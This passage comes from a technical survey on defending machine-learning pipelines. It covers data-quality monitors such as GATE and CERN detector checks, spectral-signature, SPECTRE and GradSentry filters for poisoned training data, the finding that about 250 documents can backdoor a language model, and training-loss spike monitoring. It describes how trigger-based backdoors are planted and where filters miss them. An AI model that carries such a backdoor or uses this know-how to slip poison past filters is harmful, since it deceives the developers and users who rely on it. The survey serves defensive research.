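Shankar and colleagues counted a day as bad if the model's loss rose, its predicted probabilities became unreliable, or clicks fell by more than a set amount. They set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the bad days and measured its precision, the share of alerts that were correct. In the first pipeline, 17% to 33% of days were bad, depending on how large a drop counted. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method, which compares each day with the most similar past days but, unlike GATE, doesn't group features. In the second pipeline, where 44% to 59% of days were bad, the ratio was only 1.3.

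The comparison rests on only about five bad days, 17% of a month of data, so a method has to catch all five to reach 90% recall. One hard-to-detect bad day can force the threshold down and greatly reduce precision. Under this strictest definition of a bad day, a statistical test on each feature's whole distribution matched GATE in the first pipeline, but it was too slow for more than about 10,000 features.

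Simpler methods were sometimes better. The last row of this table comes from the measurements, and the other rows reflect the team's experience with Meta's pipelines.

| Setting | Simpler choice | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| First week of use | A fixed limit, such as a 30% drop in completeness | GATE has too few earlier days to compare with |
| Only a few features | The same kind of fixed limit | Grouping has little to remove |
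| Features with only a few possible values | The number of distinct values, or the most common ones | These rarely change unless something breaks |
| Frequent faults, judged by average precision over all thresholds | The earlier nearest-neighbour method | GATE measures each day against a recent past that contains many faults |

GATE's feature groups also helped engineers find causes. In one incident, several days of investigation had not explained a drop in a model's performance. Most of the model's more than 10,000 features had at least one abnormal summary, so a list of abnormal features was useless. But many features in the most abnormal group had audio-related names, which pointed to a bug involving sound.

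### When faults become part of the history

In the factory data, bad groups stretched the reference profile enough to hide another one. A check that learns from only a few recent days is especially vulnerable to this. Suppose that a feature's completeness is normally 95%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that a recurring bug lowers it to 60%. With a seven-day history, the scores are:

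| Faulty days in the past seven | Score of another faulty day | Score of a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −35 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.3 | +0.4 |
| 3 | −1.1 | +0.8 |

A single faulty day in the past week is enough to bring the next faulty day within the usual limit of three standard deviations. After three faulty days, another looks hardly more unusual than a normal day. GATE leaves known bad days out of its final comparison but still includes them in its seven-day averages and standard deviations.

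A safer approach is to add a batch to the reference only after someone has confirmed that it is good. *DINAMO* (Gavrikov, García Pardiñas and Garfagnini, 2025) describes a system of this kind, which the LHCb experiment at the LHC was preparing to use. In tests on 1,000 synthetic datasets, with faults in 10% of the runs, the simpler of its two versions typically caught about 96% of faulty runs and flagged about 6% of good ones. The synthetic data came with correct labels, but in practice any fault that the reviewers miss enters the reference.

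### When a joint test helps

Particle detectors are useful for studying these checks because physicists can deliberately create a fault and record the real data it produces. Grosso, Lai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fast kernel methods for Data Quality Monitoring as a goodness-of-fit test*, using a small version of the muon detection chambers in the LHC's CMS experiment. They lowered either the voltage on some electrodes or the threshold above which the electronics record a signal, to 75%, 50% and 25% of normal.

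Their test trains a kernel-based classifier to tell a batch of 250, 500 or 1,000 events from 2,000 reference events. It then uses the classifier's output to score how much better a new distribution fits the batch than the reference distribution does. They compared this score with the scores of known good batches to get a p-value, the chance that a good batch would score at least as high. The main version used five variables: four signal timings and the particle's angle. For comparison, they ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each variable separately. The table gives median p-values.

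| Fault | Joint test, 250 events | Joint test, 500 events | Joint test, 1,000 events | Best single variable, 500 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at 75% | 0.0034 | 0.0000011 | below 0.0000001 | 0.40 |
| Voltage at 50% | 0.029 | 0.00034 | below 0.0000001 | 0.27 |
| Voltage at 25% | 0.14 | 0.0019 | below 0.0000001 | 0.13 |
| Threshold at 75% | 0.00000028 | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 | 0.14 |
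| Threshold at 50% | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 | 0.06 |
| Threshold at 25% | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 | 0.04 |

Good batches have a median p-value of 0.5, so most of the single-variable tests did little to distinguish faulty batches from good ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the joint test on 500 events would catch more than half of the faulty batches for every fault, while no single-variable test would catch that many for any fault. But a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 such tests lowers the p-value threshold to 0.00001, and the joint test would then miss more than half of the 500-event batches for the two larger voltage drops.

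The very small p-values are extrapolated from a fitted curve, because nobody ran millions of good batches to check them. A sixth variable, the number of signals recorded per second, could also reveal every fault on its own. Grosso and colleagues left it out of the main test because at the LHC it also varies with beam intensity. A joint test is therefore most useful when no single reliable variable responds strongly to the fault.

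Singh simulated the opposite case, a change in just one of 14 features. When people's ages gradually rose by up to 20 years, separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests raised an alarm on 90% of the affected days, while the kernel-based MMD test never did. The kernel settings may partly explain this. Singh used the defaults and lists no rescaling of the features. Without rescaling, a feature with large values would dominate the distances the kernel uses. Grosso and colleagues first rescaled all their variables to the same variance.

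The comparison by Navarro-Cerdán and colleagues, published in a 2025 journal volume, is weaker evidence about working pipelines because its data were synthetic. They added noise to one or both of two bell-shaped features, in 42 combinations of mean and spread, and compared their version of Hotelling's T² with four standard tests that examine one feature at a time. All five detected shifts in the mean. Only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests, which compare whole distributions, also detected changes in spread. T² missed these changes even when the noise was as large as the feature's own variation, which increases the feature's standard deviation by about 41%. The study did not test faults that break the correlation between features, where examining features together should help most.

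### The 2026 ATLAS benchmark

*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (Wang, November 2026) is a more demanding evaluation. It uses 39,828 blocks of real collision data, each typically covering about a minute, from 217 runs of the ATLAS detector in 2015 and 2016. Wang added eight types of simulated defect to the real events, at three strengths, and trained each anomaly detector only on runs earlier than those it was tested on.

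At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best detector, a classifier that examined how each block differed from the rest of its run, caught 43% of the defective blocks. A simpler scan of the same differences caught 25%, and fixed reference profiles built from other runs caught only 5% to 7%. Good runs differed from each other much more than blocks within a run did, so a profile broad enough to accept every good run also accepted most defects. The best detector found nearly all the strongest defects and almost none of the weakest. Even a test given in advance the pattern each defect would produce caught only 63%.

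The 1% rate was also an average over very uneven runs. In one group of 30 test runs, one run produced 79 of the 105 false alarms, probably because operating conditions had changed partway through. An operator would have seen few false alarms for weeks and then dozens in one day.

### From accidents to tampering

These results suggest that the checks would catch careless tampering. If an intruder replaced a large part of a batch with very different material, the batch would look much like one with a serious accidental fault. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can make a smaller change, so the detection rates for accidents probably overstate how often the checks would catch deliberate attacks.

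When Wang left a type of defect out of the classifier's training, the share of those defects it caught fell to 18%, less than the simpler scan's 25%. Adding generic artificial failures to the training raised this share to 34% but lowered performance on familiar defects by three percentage points. None of these results involved an attacker, but a new method of tampering could also be unlike anything in a detector's training data.

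In one run, every event that Wang read carried an error flag from part of the detector, so comparing the run's blocks with each other could not reveal the fault. A comparison with similar runs ranked the run only tenth most unusual out of 215. Tampering that began before an engineer collected the reference data would be hidden in the same way.

Wang also tested real blocks in which bursts of electronic noise affected a few per cent of the events. The detectors separated these blocks from unaffected ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.55, barely better than chance. A flag on each event, by contrast, identified the noise directly. Poisoning often affects an even smaller share of the data.

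GATE is also limited as a defence because Shankar and colleagues designed it to predict drops in performance. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged would not make a day count as bad, so an alert that day would count as a false alarm.

Tampered data can look more normal than clean data. In *Picket*, Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020) trained a model to predict each column of a table from the others. Rows with accidental errors were hard to predict because their values did not fit together. But early in training, poisoned rows tended to be easier to predict than clean ones, probably because effective poison is often concentrated in a few places, so the model learns it quickly. A check that ranked rows only by how poorly they were predicted would have placed the poisoned ones among the safest.

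Liu and colleagues removed rows at both extremes. On a table of wine measurements, poisoning had reduced one classifier's accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, and removing these rows restored it to 75.0%. This case was relatively easy because 20% of the rows were poisoned and the attack aimed to reduce accuracy overall.

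## Can poisoned examples be found in a model's internal representations?

Poisoned examples can often be found in a model's internal representations if they make up at least about 1 per cent of the examples being tested. A photograph of a plane with one grey pixel and the wrong label is almost identical, as raw data, to any other photograph of a plane. But once a model has learned to react to that pixel, its representations of the poisoned photographs tend to differ from those of the rest, and a developer can search for that difference. The search gets harder as the poisoned share shrinks, and a backdoor in a large language model may need a poisoned share of only about one part in a million.

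### Why a trained model separates what raw data does not

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poisoned examples in the internal representations of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took images from one class, added a small mark such as a coloured pixel, and gave them the label of another class. In a late layer of a trained network, the marked images separated from the clean images with the same label. The two groups were indistinguishable in the raw pixels, because ordinary photographs within a class differ from each other by far more than one pixel.

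This probably happens because the mark predicts the label so well. To fit the poisoned examples, the network has to classify some planes as birds, and only the mark distinguishes those planes from the others. Training therefore strengthens the network's response to the mark until it outweighs the evidence that the picture shows a plane. By the late layers, that response makes up a large part of the representation.

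Simple measurements can still miss the poison. The lengths of the clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially, and the average barely moved. In one test, the poison shifted the average representation of the bird class, which had a length of 78.8 units, by 6.2 units. The poison showed up mostly as extra variation in one direction. The largest singular value of the centred representations, which reflects how much they vary along their main direction, rose by 35% in that test and by 85% in a second.

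### Spectral signatures, step by step

Tran and colleagues called this extra variation a spectral signature and built a filter around it:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Group the training examples by label and compute each one's representation.
3. Centre each group by subtracting its average representation.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most. This is the top singular direction, and it is the same as the first direction in principal component analysis.
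5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², where rᵢ is its representation and r̄ is the group's average.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch.

The developer has to guess the largest plausible number of poisoned examples, and the filter removes 1.5 times that many examples from each group.

Suppose clean representations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 5% of a group is poisoned and lies 6 units away. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 1.7 to the variance along the line between the clean and poisoned examples, so the variance is 2.7 along that line and 1 in other directions. Step 4 therefore finds that line. A typical poisoned example is 5.7 units from the overall average and scores about 32, while clean examples score about 1 on average.

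In the eight main attacks, 250 poisoned images made the model misclassify between 74% and 99.8% of marked test images. The filter missed between 0 and 57 of the 250. After retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data. With 500 poisoned images, the filter missed at most seven. The filter did worst on the weakest attack, probably because the model had learned to respond less strongly to that mark.

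These results required discarding many clean images. For 250 poisoned images, the procedure removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the clean data. The retrained models were still about 92% to 93% accurate, so the loss did little harm here. But the filter removes the same number of images even when none are poisoned, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a dataset has been tampered with.

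### How large a gap guarantees separation?

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the filter should work. If ε is the poisoned share of a group, and neither the clean nor the poisoned examples have a variance above σ² in any direction, the condition is

(gap between the two means)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The proof starts from the extra variance in the example above, which in general is ε(1 − ε) × gap². When the gap just meets the condition, this equals 6(1 − ε)σ². If ε is 5%, that is 5.7σ², far more than the clean data can vary in any direction, so the top singular direction must point largely toward the poison. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, to show that some cutoff on the score puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side.

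Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary. Reworking the proof confirms that the constant 6 is large enough for poisoned shares up to about 5%, but it can be too small for larger ones. At 20%, for example, two lopsided distributions can meet the condition but overlap too much for any cutoff to work.

Taking square roots gives the gap that the condition requires:

| Poisoned share of the group | Gap that guarantees separation |
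|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| One in a million | 2,450σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it has to cover the worst possible distributions and real ones are usually easier to filter. The filter would still work well on the invented example, where the gap was only 6σ, if the data followed normal distributions.

The original experiments also did not meet the condition. Poison shifts a group's mean by ε times the gap. If the test on birds used 500 poisoned images among 5,500, as the paper's plots do, a shift of 6.2 implies a gap of about 68. The clean bird images had a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction, so the gap was about 4σ, half the gap the formula requires at that share of poison. The filter still removed nearly all the poison in the tests of that size.

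Detection still depends on the poisoned share, however. If one example in a million is poisoned, even a gap of 11σ adds only 0.012% to the variance in the direction of the gap, which is less than the chance error in a variance estimated from a million examples. The poisoned example would still look extreme to a developer who knew which direction to check, but the overall variation would not reveal that direction.

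### Poison hidden by ordinary variation

The top singular direction can also miss poison when clean examples vary a lot in some other direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this was common. In one CIFAR-10 test, 125 images of trucks with a single altered pixel and the label "deer" produced a backdoor that worked 63% of the time. The original filter removed only clean images, and the backdoor worked 83% of the time after retraining.

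They fix this by first whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in all directions. The squared length of a whitened vector is the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example of character and token counts, clean batches had a variance of 1.9 along the main direction and 0.1 along the other. Suppose that 5% of the data is poisoned and lies 2 units away along the second direction. This adds 0.19 to the variance there, for a total of 0.29, which is still far below the 1.9 along the main direction. After dividing by the clean variances, the totals are 1 along the main direction and 2.9 along the second, so the poison now stands out.

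But this requires the covariance of the clean data alone. If the developer estimates the covariance from the mixture, whitening divides the variance along the second direction by 0.29 instead of 0.1, so both directions end up with a variance of 1. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that ordinary whitening makes all directions equivalent, so the top direction is no more likely to point toward the poison than anywhere else.

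### Estimating what is normal from contaminated data

The developer usually has no separate set of clean examples, so they have to estimate the clean data's mean and covariance from the contaminated data. Hayase and colleagues did this with a method that Diakonikolas and others published in 2017. A small group of examples can badly distort a mean or covariance only by being extreme in some way, so the algorithm searches for such extremes.

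The algorithm first pairs up examples at random and subtracts one from the other in each pair. The differences average zero whatever the original mean was, so the covariance can be estimated before the mean. However, one poisoned example spoils a pair, so 5% contamination becomes almost 10%. The algorithm computes the covariance of the differences and discards any difference with a very large Mahalanobis distance. It then looks for a combination of squares and products of features that varies much more than it would if the data were Gaussian with that covariance. If it finds one, it removes the differences with the most extreme values of that combination and starts again. When no combination stands out, it accepts the covariance. It then whitens the data and estimates the mean in a similar way, removing extreme values along any direction whose variance is well above 1.

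If the clean data follow a bell curve, the error in the result depends on the poisoned share but hardly at all on the number of dimensions. However, the number of examples needed grows as the square of the ratio of dimensions to poisoned share. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, so a 5% share would require nearly 7 billion examples, ignoring constant factors, and each class had only 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore first reduced the data to far fewer directions. Even 20 directions would require 160,000 examples by the same calculation, so the method worked better in practice than the theory guarantees.

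No fixed number of directions worked for every attack. Keeping 20 directions removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. An automatic rule, which picks the number that makes the whitened data look most anomalous, removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% at worst.

The last step is to score the whitened examples. Squared length gives every direction equal weight, so noise can hide weak poison. Projection onto the top direction ignores all the others, so it misses poison spread over several directions. Hayase and colleagues used a compromise, the quantum entropy score, which gives more weight to directions with more excess variance. On one attack with 500 poisoned images, projection onto the top direction missed 118, squared length missed 3, and the quantum entropy score missed none.

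The table shows how many poisoned images the method removed with and without each kind of whitening. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned image carried one of the three pixels.

| Mark | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One wave pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
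| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

All these tests used images of trucks labeled "deer". Results were less consistent with other pairs of classes. When 125 images of dogs were labeled "cat" and each was marked with one of three trigger pixels, the method removed only one of them, and the backdoor worked 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined.

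### Tuning the filter for models of code

Researchers still use spectral signatures. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses them to pick out suspicious examples in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data. But later users have often copied the original settings, which may not suit other kinds of data.

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) examined this for models that write a short summary of a Python function. The backdoor made a model describe any function containing the trigger as safely loaded from disk. The researchers tried 28 versions of the filter against nine attacks, varying the number of singular directions, the model that supplied the representations and the amount of data removed. After filtering with each of the 252 combinations, they retrained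 the model and measured how often the backdoor still worked. Without a filter, the backdoor always worked, even when 1% of the data was poisoned.

The usual setting, with ten directions, stopped four of the attacks completely. The table shows the other five.

| Trigger | Poisoned share | Backdoor success, usual setting | Backdoor success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dead code every time | 5% | 98% | 28% |
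| The same dead code every time | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Randomly generated dead code | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Randomly generated dead code | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Changes tailored to each function | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The results with the best settings are an optimistic guide to what a defender could achieve, because Le and colleagues chose those settings after seeing the results. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the backdoor's success, and so can't choose settings this way.

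Surprisingly, the usual setting stopped all three attacks at the lowest share, 1%. One likely reason is that every version of the filter removed 10% or 15% of the data. At a share of 1%, it could discard at least nine clean examples for every poisoned one and still remove all the poison, while at 10% it could discard far fewer. At 1%, the backdoor worked 11% of the time on average when the filter used ten or more directions, and 98% of the time when it used three or fewer. Le and colleagues report that fewer directions worked better at higher shares, but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

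Researchers have often judged these filters by recall, the share of the poison that they remove. Across all the settings, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how well the filter stopped the backdoor. The share of the remaining data that was clean had a stronger correlation, at 0.76. Recall doesn't reflect how much poison there was to begin with. A filter that removes 90% of the poison leaves ten times as many poisoned examples when the original share was 10% as when it was 1%.

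In a smaller test on the newer model Qwen2.5-Coder, the tuned filter left a dataset that was 99.92% clean, but a backdoor with a fixed trigger still worked every time.

### Scoring each example's gradient

These filters have to train a model on the poisoned data before they can inspect it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid this for fine-tuning, the stage in which a developer adapts an existing language model with a smaller dataset. For each example, they compute the gradient of the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and find its 16 largest singular values. They divide each value by the total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆ and compute the spectral entropy:

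H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. For example, with four singular values and log 4 in the denominator, shares of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% would score 0.31, while 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would score 0.92. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example scores higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from it. They plot the distribution of scores and set the threshold in the valley between its low and high peaks. If there is no clear valley, they use a fixed threshold of 0.7.

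The tests used the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the backdoor never worked afterwards. It also caught every poisoned example at each poisoning rate tested from 1% to 90%. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

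False alarms depended heavily on the dataset. When none of the data was poisoned, the filter removed less than 0.6% of each of three datasets but 10.6% of the fourth, a set of web search questions. When that dataset was poisoned, more than 40% of the examples the filter removed were clean.

The test may also have been easier than it looks, because every attack added the same phrase to the answer, inviting the user to click a malicious link. The output layer's gradient is a sum of rank-one terms, one per predicted token, so an answer of three tokens can have at most three nonzero singular values and can't score above 0.40. Adding a long phrase to a short answer raises the maximum score with or without a trigger, so the filter may have been responding partly to answer length. A backdoor that replaced one short answer with another would be a harder test, but the experiments did not include one.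 An attacker who knows how a filter works may also be able to design poison that gets past it, although this filter caught all the poison in the one such attack that Zhao and colleagues tried.

### When the number of poisoned documents stays fixed

In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence that larger training sets do not dilute poison, contrary to what developers once had some reason to expect. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase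 appeared.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. The backdoor was about equally strong in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor.

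The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a backdoor in a model that uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000. Again, the poisoned share of the data did not determine success, since 750 examples were sometimes too few even when they made up 49% of the data. Anthropic notes that the 250-document result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The 250-document study also did not test whether these backdoors would survive the further training that developers give a model before release. In one experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

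A fixed number of documents is a serious problem for a test that depends on the poisoned share. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Applying Tran and colleagues' condition to the share of tokens gives:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Gap that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 410σ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 1,930σ |

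The gap needed to guarantee detection grows with the square root of the amount of clean data, while the attacker's work stays the same. A smaller gap may be enough in practice, but there is no reason to expect the actual gap to grow just because the developer adds clean text.

Zhao and colleagues score each example separately, which avoids part of this problem because an example's score doesn't depend on how many others are poisoned, though the filter's threshold still does. A few hundred poisoned documents among many millions would not produce a visible second peak, so the filter would have to use its fixed threshold. The lowest poisoned share they tested, 1%, was about 6,000 times the share in the largest model's data, and they did not test the method on pretraining.

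A developer with a very large dataset can tolerate many false alarms, because losing 1% of the good documents does little harm. The filter's success depends on how many poisoned documents remain. If the attacker planted 250, a filter that removes 90% of them would leave 25, probably too few for the gibberish backdoor. If the attacker planted 5,000, it would leave 500, which is more than enough, even though the original 5,000 would be only about 0.003% of the largest model's training data.

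Testing data in smaller groups can raise the poisoned share within a group. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were only 0.5% of the whole dataset but about 5% of one class, and grouping by label made them much easier to find. Pretraining text has no such labels, but a developer can test each source separately before mixing them. If all 250 poisoned documents arrived in one supplier's delivery of 5,000 documents, they would make up 5% of it. Grouping by source would not bring them together if the attacker had spread them across hundreds of websites.

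## What do losses and gradients reveal while training runs?

Once poisoned text gets past a filter and into training, a developer can watch how the model responds to each batch. Large, sudden faults show up almost at once in the loss and the gradient. But bad data, faulty hardware and unstable optimization can all produce similar spikes, and a small fault may change the model without producing any spike.

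### What the software can measure at each step

Recording the loss and the gradient norm adds little computation because training already computes the loss and the gradient. Most runs also clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its norm exceeds a limit, often 1. A monitor should read the norm before clipping, because afterwards every gradient that exceeded the limit has the same norm.

The overall gradient norm can hide a fault in a single layer. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each with a gradient norm of 0.1. The overall norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1. If one layer's norm triples, the overall norm rises only to 1.04. Measuring each layer separately would reveal the change, but checking 100 norms at every step creates more chances for a false alarm than checking one.

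The size of the weight update is a separate measurement because the optimizer does not apply the gradient directly. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the general size of the steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large gradient therefore causes an unusually large update only if it is large compared with that weight's recent gradients.

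Developers can also monitor values inside the model. Language models use attention, which scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and converts the scores into weights. If one score becomes far larger than the others, its token gets nearly all the weight, and training can become unstable.

| Signal | What it can expose | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Garbled text, damaged weights, runaway training | It averages over all tokens, so a few bad ones hardly affect it |
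| Gradient norm | Unusual batches, errors in computing the gradient | Sound runs have spikes too |
| Norm of each layer's gradient | A fault confined to one layer | More readings, so more false alarms |
| Size of the weight update | A gradient error that reaches the weights | Several causes look alike |
| Largest attention score | Instability that is building up, or an error inside attention | Some model designs keep the scores small whatever the data |

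### Scoring each step against recent ones

A fixed limit on the gradient norm suits only part of a run, because the norm usually falls as the model improves. Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, replace it with a limit that follows recent steps. Their method keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ, starting from the first 25 steps. It scores each new gradient norm g in the same way as Marin's check on update sizes, z = (g − μ) / σ, and then updates the averages:

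μ ← 0.97μ + 0.03g

σ² ← 0.97σ² + 0.03(g − μ)²

If z is above 2.5, the software shrinks the gradient until its norm is μ + (2.5²/z)σ, so more extreme gradients end up with norms closer to the mean. It then updates μ and σ with the shrunken norm to keep a spike from inflating later limits.

Suppose μ is 0.20, σ is 0.05, and a gradient has a norm of 0.90. A fixed limit of 1 would leave the gradient unchanged, although its norm is 4.5 times the average. Its z-score is 14, so the new method shrinks the norm to 0.20 + (6.25/14) × 0.05, or about 0.22.

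Kumar and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and counted 12 loss spikes without clipping, six with a fixed clipping limit of 1, and none with their own clipping method. At a learning rate five times as high, training failed with either kind of clipping. A threshold of 2.5, like Marin's threshold of 2, would be too low for an alarm that called an engineer, because a normal distribution would put about 74 of this run's 12,000 steps above it by chance. The normal distribution was also only an approximation. A statistical test rejected it for a sample of steps from early in training, and a later sample only just passed.

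The open-source training library OLMo-core includes a monitor that records spikes in the loss and gradient norm without altering the gradient. It counts a spike if either value is more than six standard deviations above its mean over the previous 128 steps, and it reports the share of the last 10,000 steps that had spikes (*Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor*).

In the example above, this monitor's limit would be 0.20 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.50, so it would count the norm of 0.90 as a spike. But it then adds the full 0.90 to its history, which raises the standard deviation to 0.08 and the limit to 0.68. For the next 128 steps, a norm of 0.60 would no longer count as a spike. Faulty days caused the same problem in GATE's seven-day history. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes a score based on the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme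 values barely affect.

Any of these running averages will also follow a slow change, so damage that builds up gradually may never look unusual.

### Why the last batch is often not to blame

If the loss jumps and does not recover, the usual response is to load a checkpoint from before the spike, skip some batches and resume. Google's researchers saw about 20 spikes while training the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. According to *COPUS* (2026), they went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data that seemed to have triggered the spike. This can delay training. Kumar and colleagues cite a 65-billion-parameter model whose spikes added 30 days to its training. Many teams therefore leave narrow spikes alone and roll back only for wide ones. The *K2-V2* team did this after seeing that wide spikes sometimes harmed the model's performance on later tasks.

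Even if skipping a batch prevents a loss spike, the batch may not be bad. When the PaLM team replayed the batches that had preceded a spike, the spike did not reliably return. The team suspected that spikes came from rare combinations of a particular batch and a particular optimizer state.

Adam's two averages can cause this. In a common setting, m keeps 90% of its old value at each step, while v keeps 99.9% and so adapts much more slowly. Suppose a weight's gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger and keeps the same sign. After ten steps, m is 6.9 times its old value but √v is only 1.4 times its old value, so the update is almost five times its usual size. If v kept only 95% at each step, the update would be just 8% larger than usual. The loss may then rise on an ordinary batch, because the oversized updates began several steps earlier.

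*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes that fit this explanation. The spikes recurred on three kinds of processor and with different tokenization methods. The researchers could not trace them to any training example, but prevented them by making v adapt faster and changing the order of operations in the model's layers.

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found that the usual remedy, skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state, only postponed the next spike. Hiding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

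Instability can also build up for most of a run before it shows in the loss. Chen and colleagues trained two 404-million-parameter models whose loss curves were nearly identical until late in training, when the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse and never recovered. They traced such failures to rounding in the model's last layer, which computes a score for every possible next token. Only the differences between scores affect the prediction, so in exact arithmetic the scores can all drift upward together harmlessly. But bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If two scores of 2.5 and 3.5 drift up by 300, they round to 302 and 304. This doubles the difference, so the second token goes from 2.7 times as likely as the first to 7.4 times as likely. In their tests, computing this layer in 32-bit format kept training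 stable, and the size of the scores gave an earlier warning than the loss.

Sometimes the data causes a spike. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to sequences with almost no variety, such as one token repeated from beginning to end.

### How much random noise can a run absorb?

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Garg and colleagues tested when bad data makes training fail. They inserted random tokens into clean text from the data mix for Meta's Llama 4 and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. Because chance affects stability, they trained each configuration 20 times with different random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged with the same settings.

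Noise caused divergence, but usually only in large amounts. With 540 million parameters, no run diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and every run did at 70%. Larger models diverged more easily, and adding depth raised the risk much more than adding width. In a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters, 3 of the 20 runs diverged with only 5% noise.

Noise drawn from only five different tokens caused more failures than noise drawn from all 200,000, and whether those five were common or rare in ordinary text made almost no difference. Inserting noise between the original tokens was more harmful than overwriting them with noise.

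Many of the outcomes depended on chance. Of four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise, two diverged, one had a spike and recovered, and one trained smoothly. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean. Even among the runs that stayed stable, models trained with more noise were worse at predicting clean text.

Zhang and colleagues also raised the learning rate to make runs on clean text diverge, and compared the two kinds of failure at step 1,000.

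| Measurement | Failure from noise | Failure from a high learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attention score above which some runs diverged | About 1,800 | About 4,000 |
| Size of the weights | Smaller, and did not grow with more noise | Larger, and grew with the learning rate |

The noisy runs never reached 4,000, even when all of them failed. If training diverges with a score between the two limits, bad data is the more likely cause. The same limits held in larger models and in one that sends each token through only some of its parts. But they apply to a configuration as a whole, so a particular run can exceed its limit and still finish normally. The study did not test noise combined with a very high learning rate.

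The diagnosis may not work for models that use QK-layernorm, a common technique that rescales the vectors used to compute attention scores. When Zhang and colleagues added it, the scores fell sharply and no run diverged, even at 70% noise. This helps training but removes the symptom that would have revealed the bad data.

### When the hardware gives wrong answers

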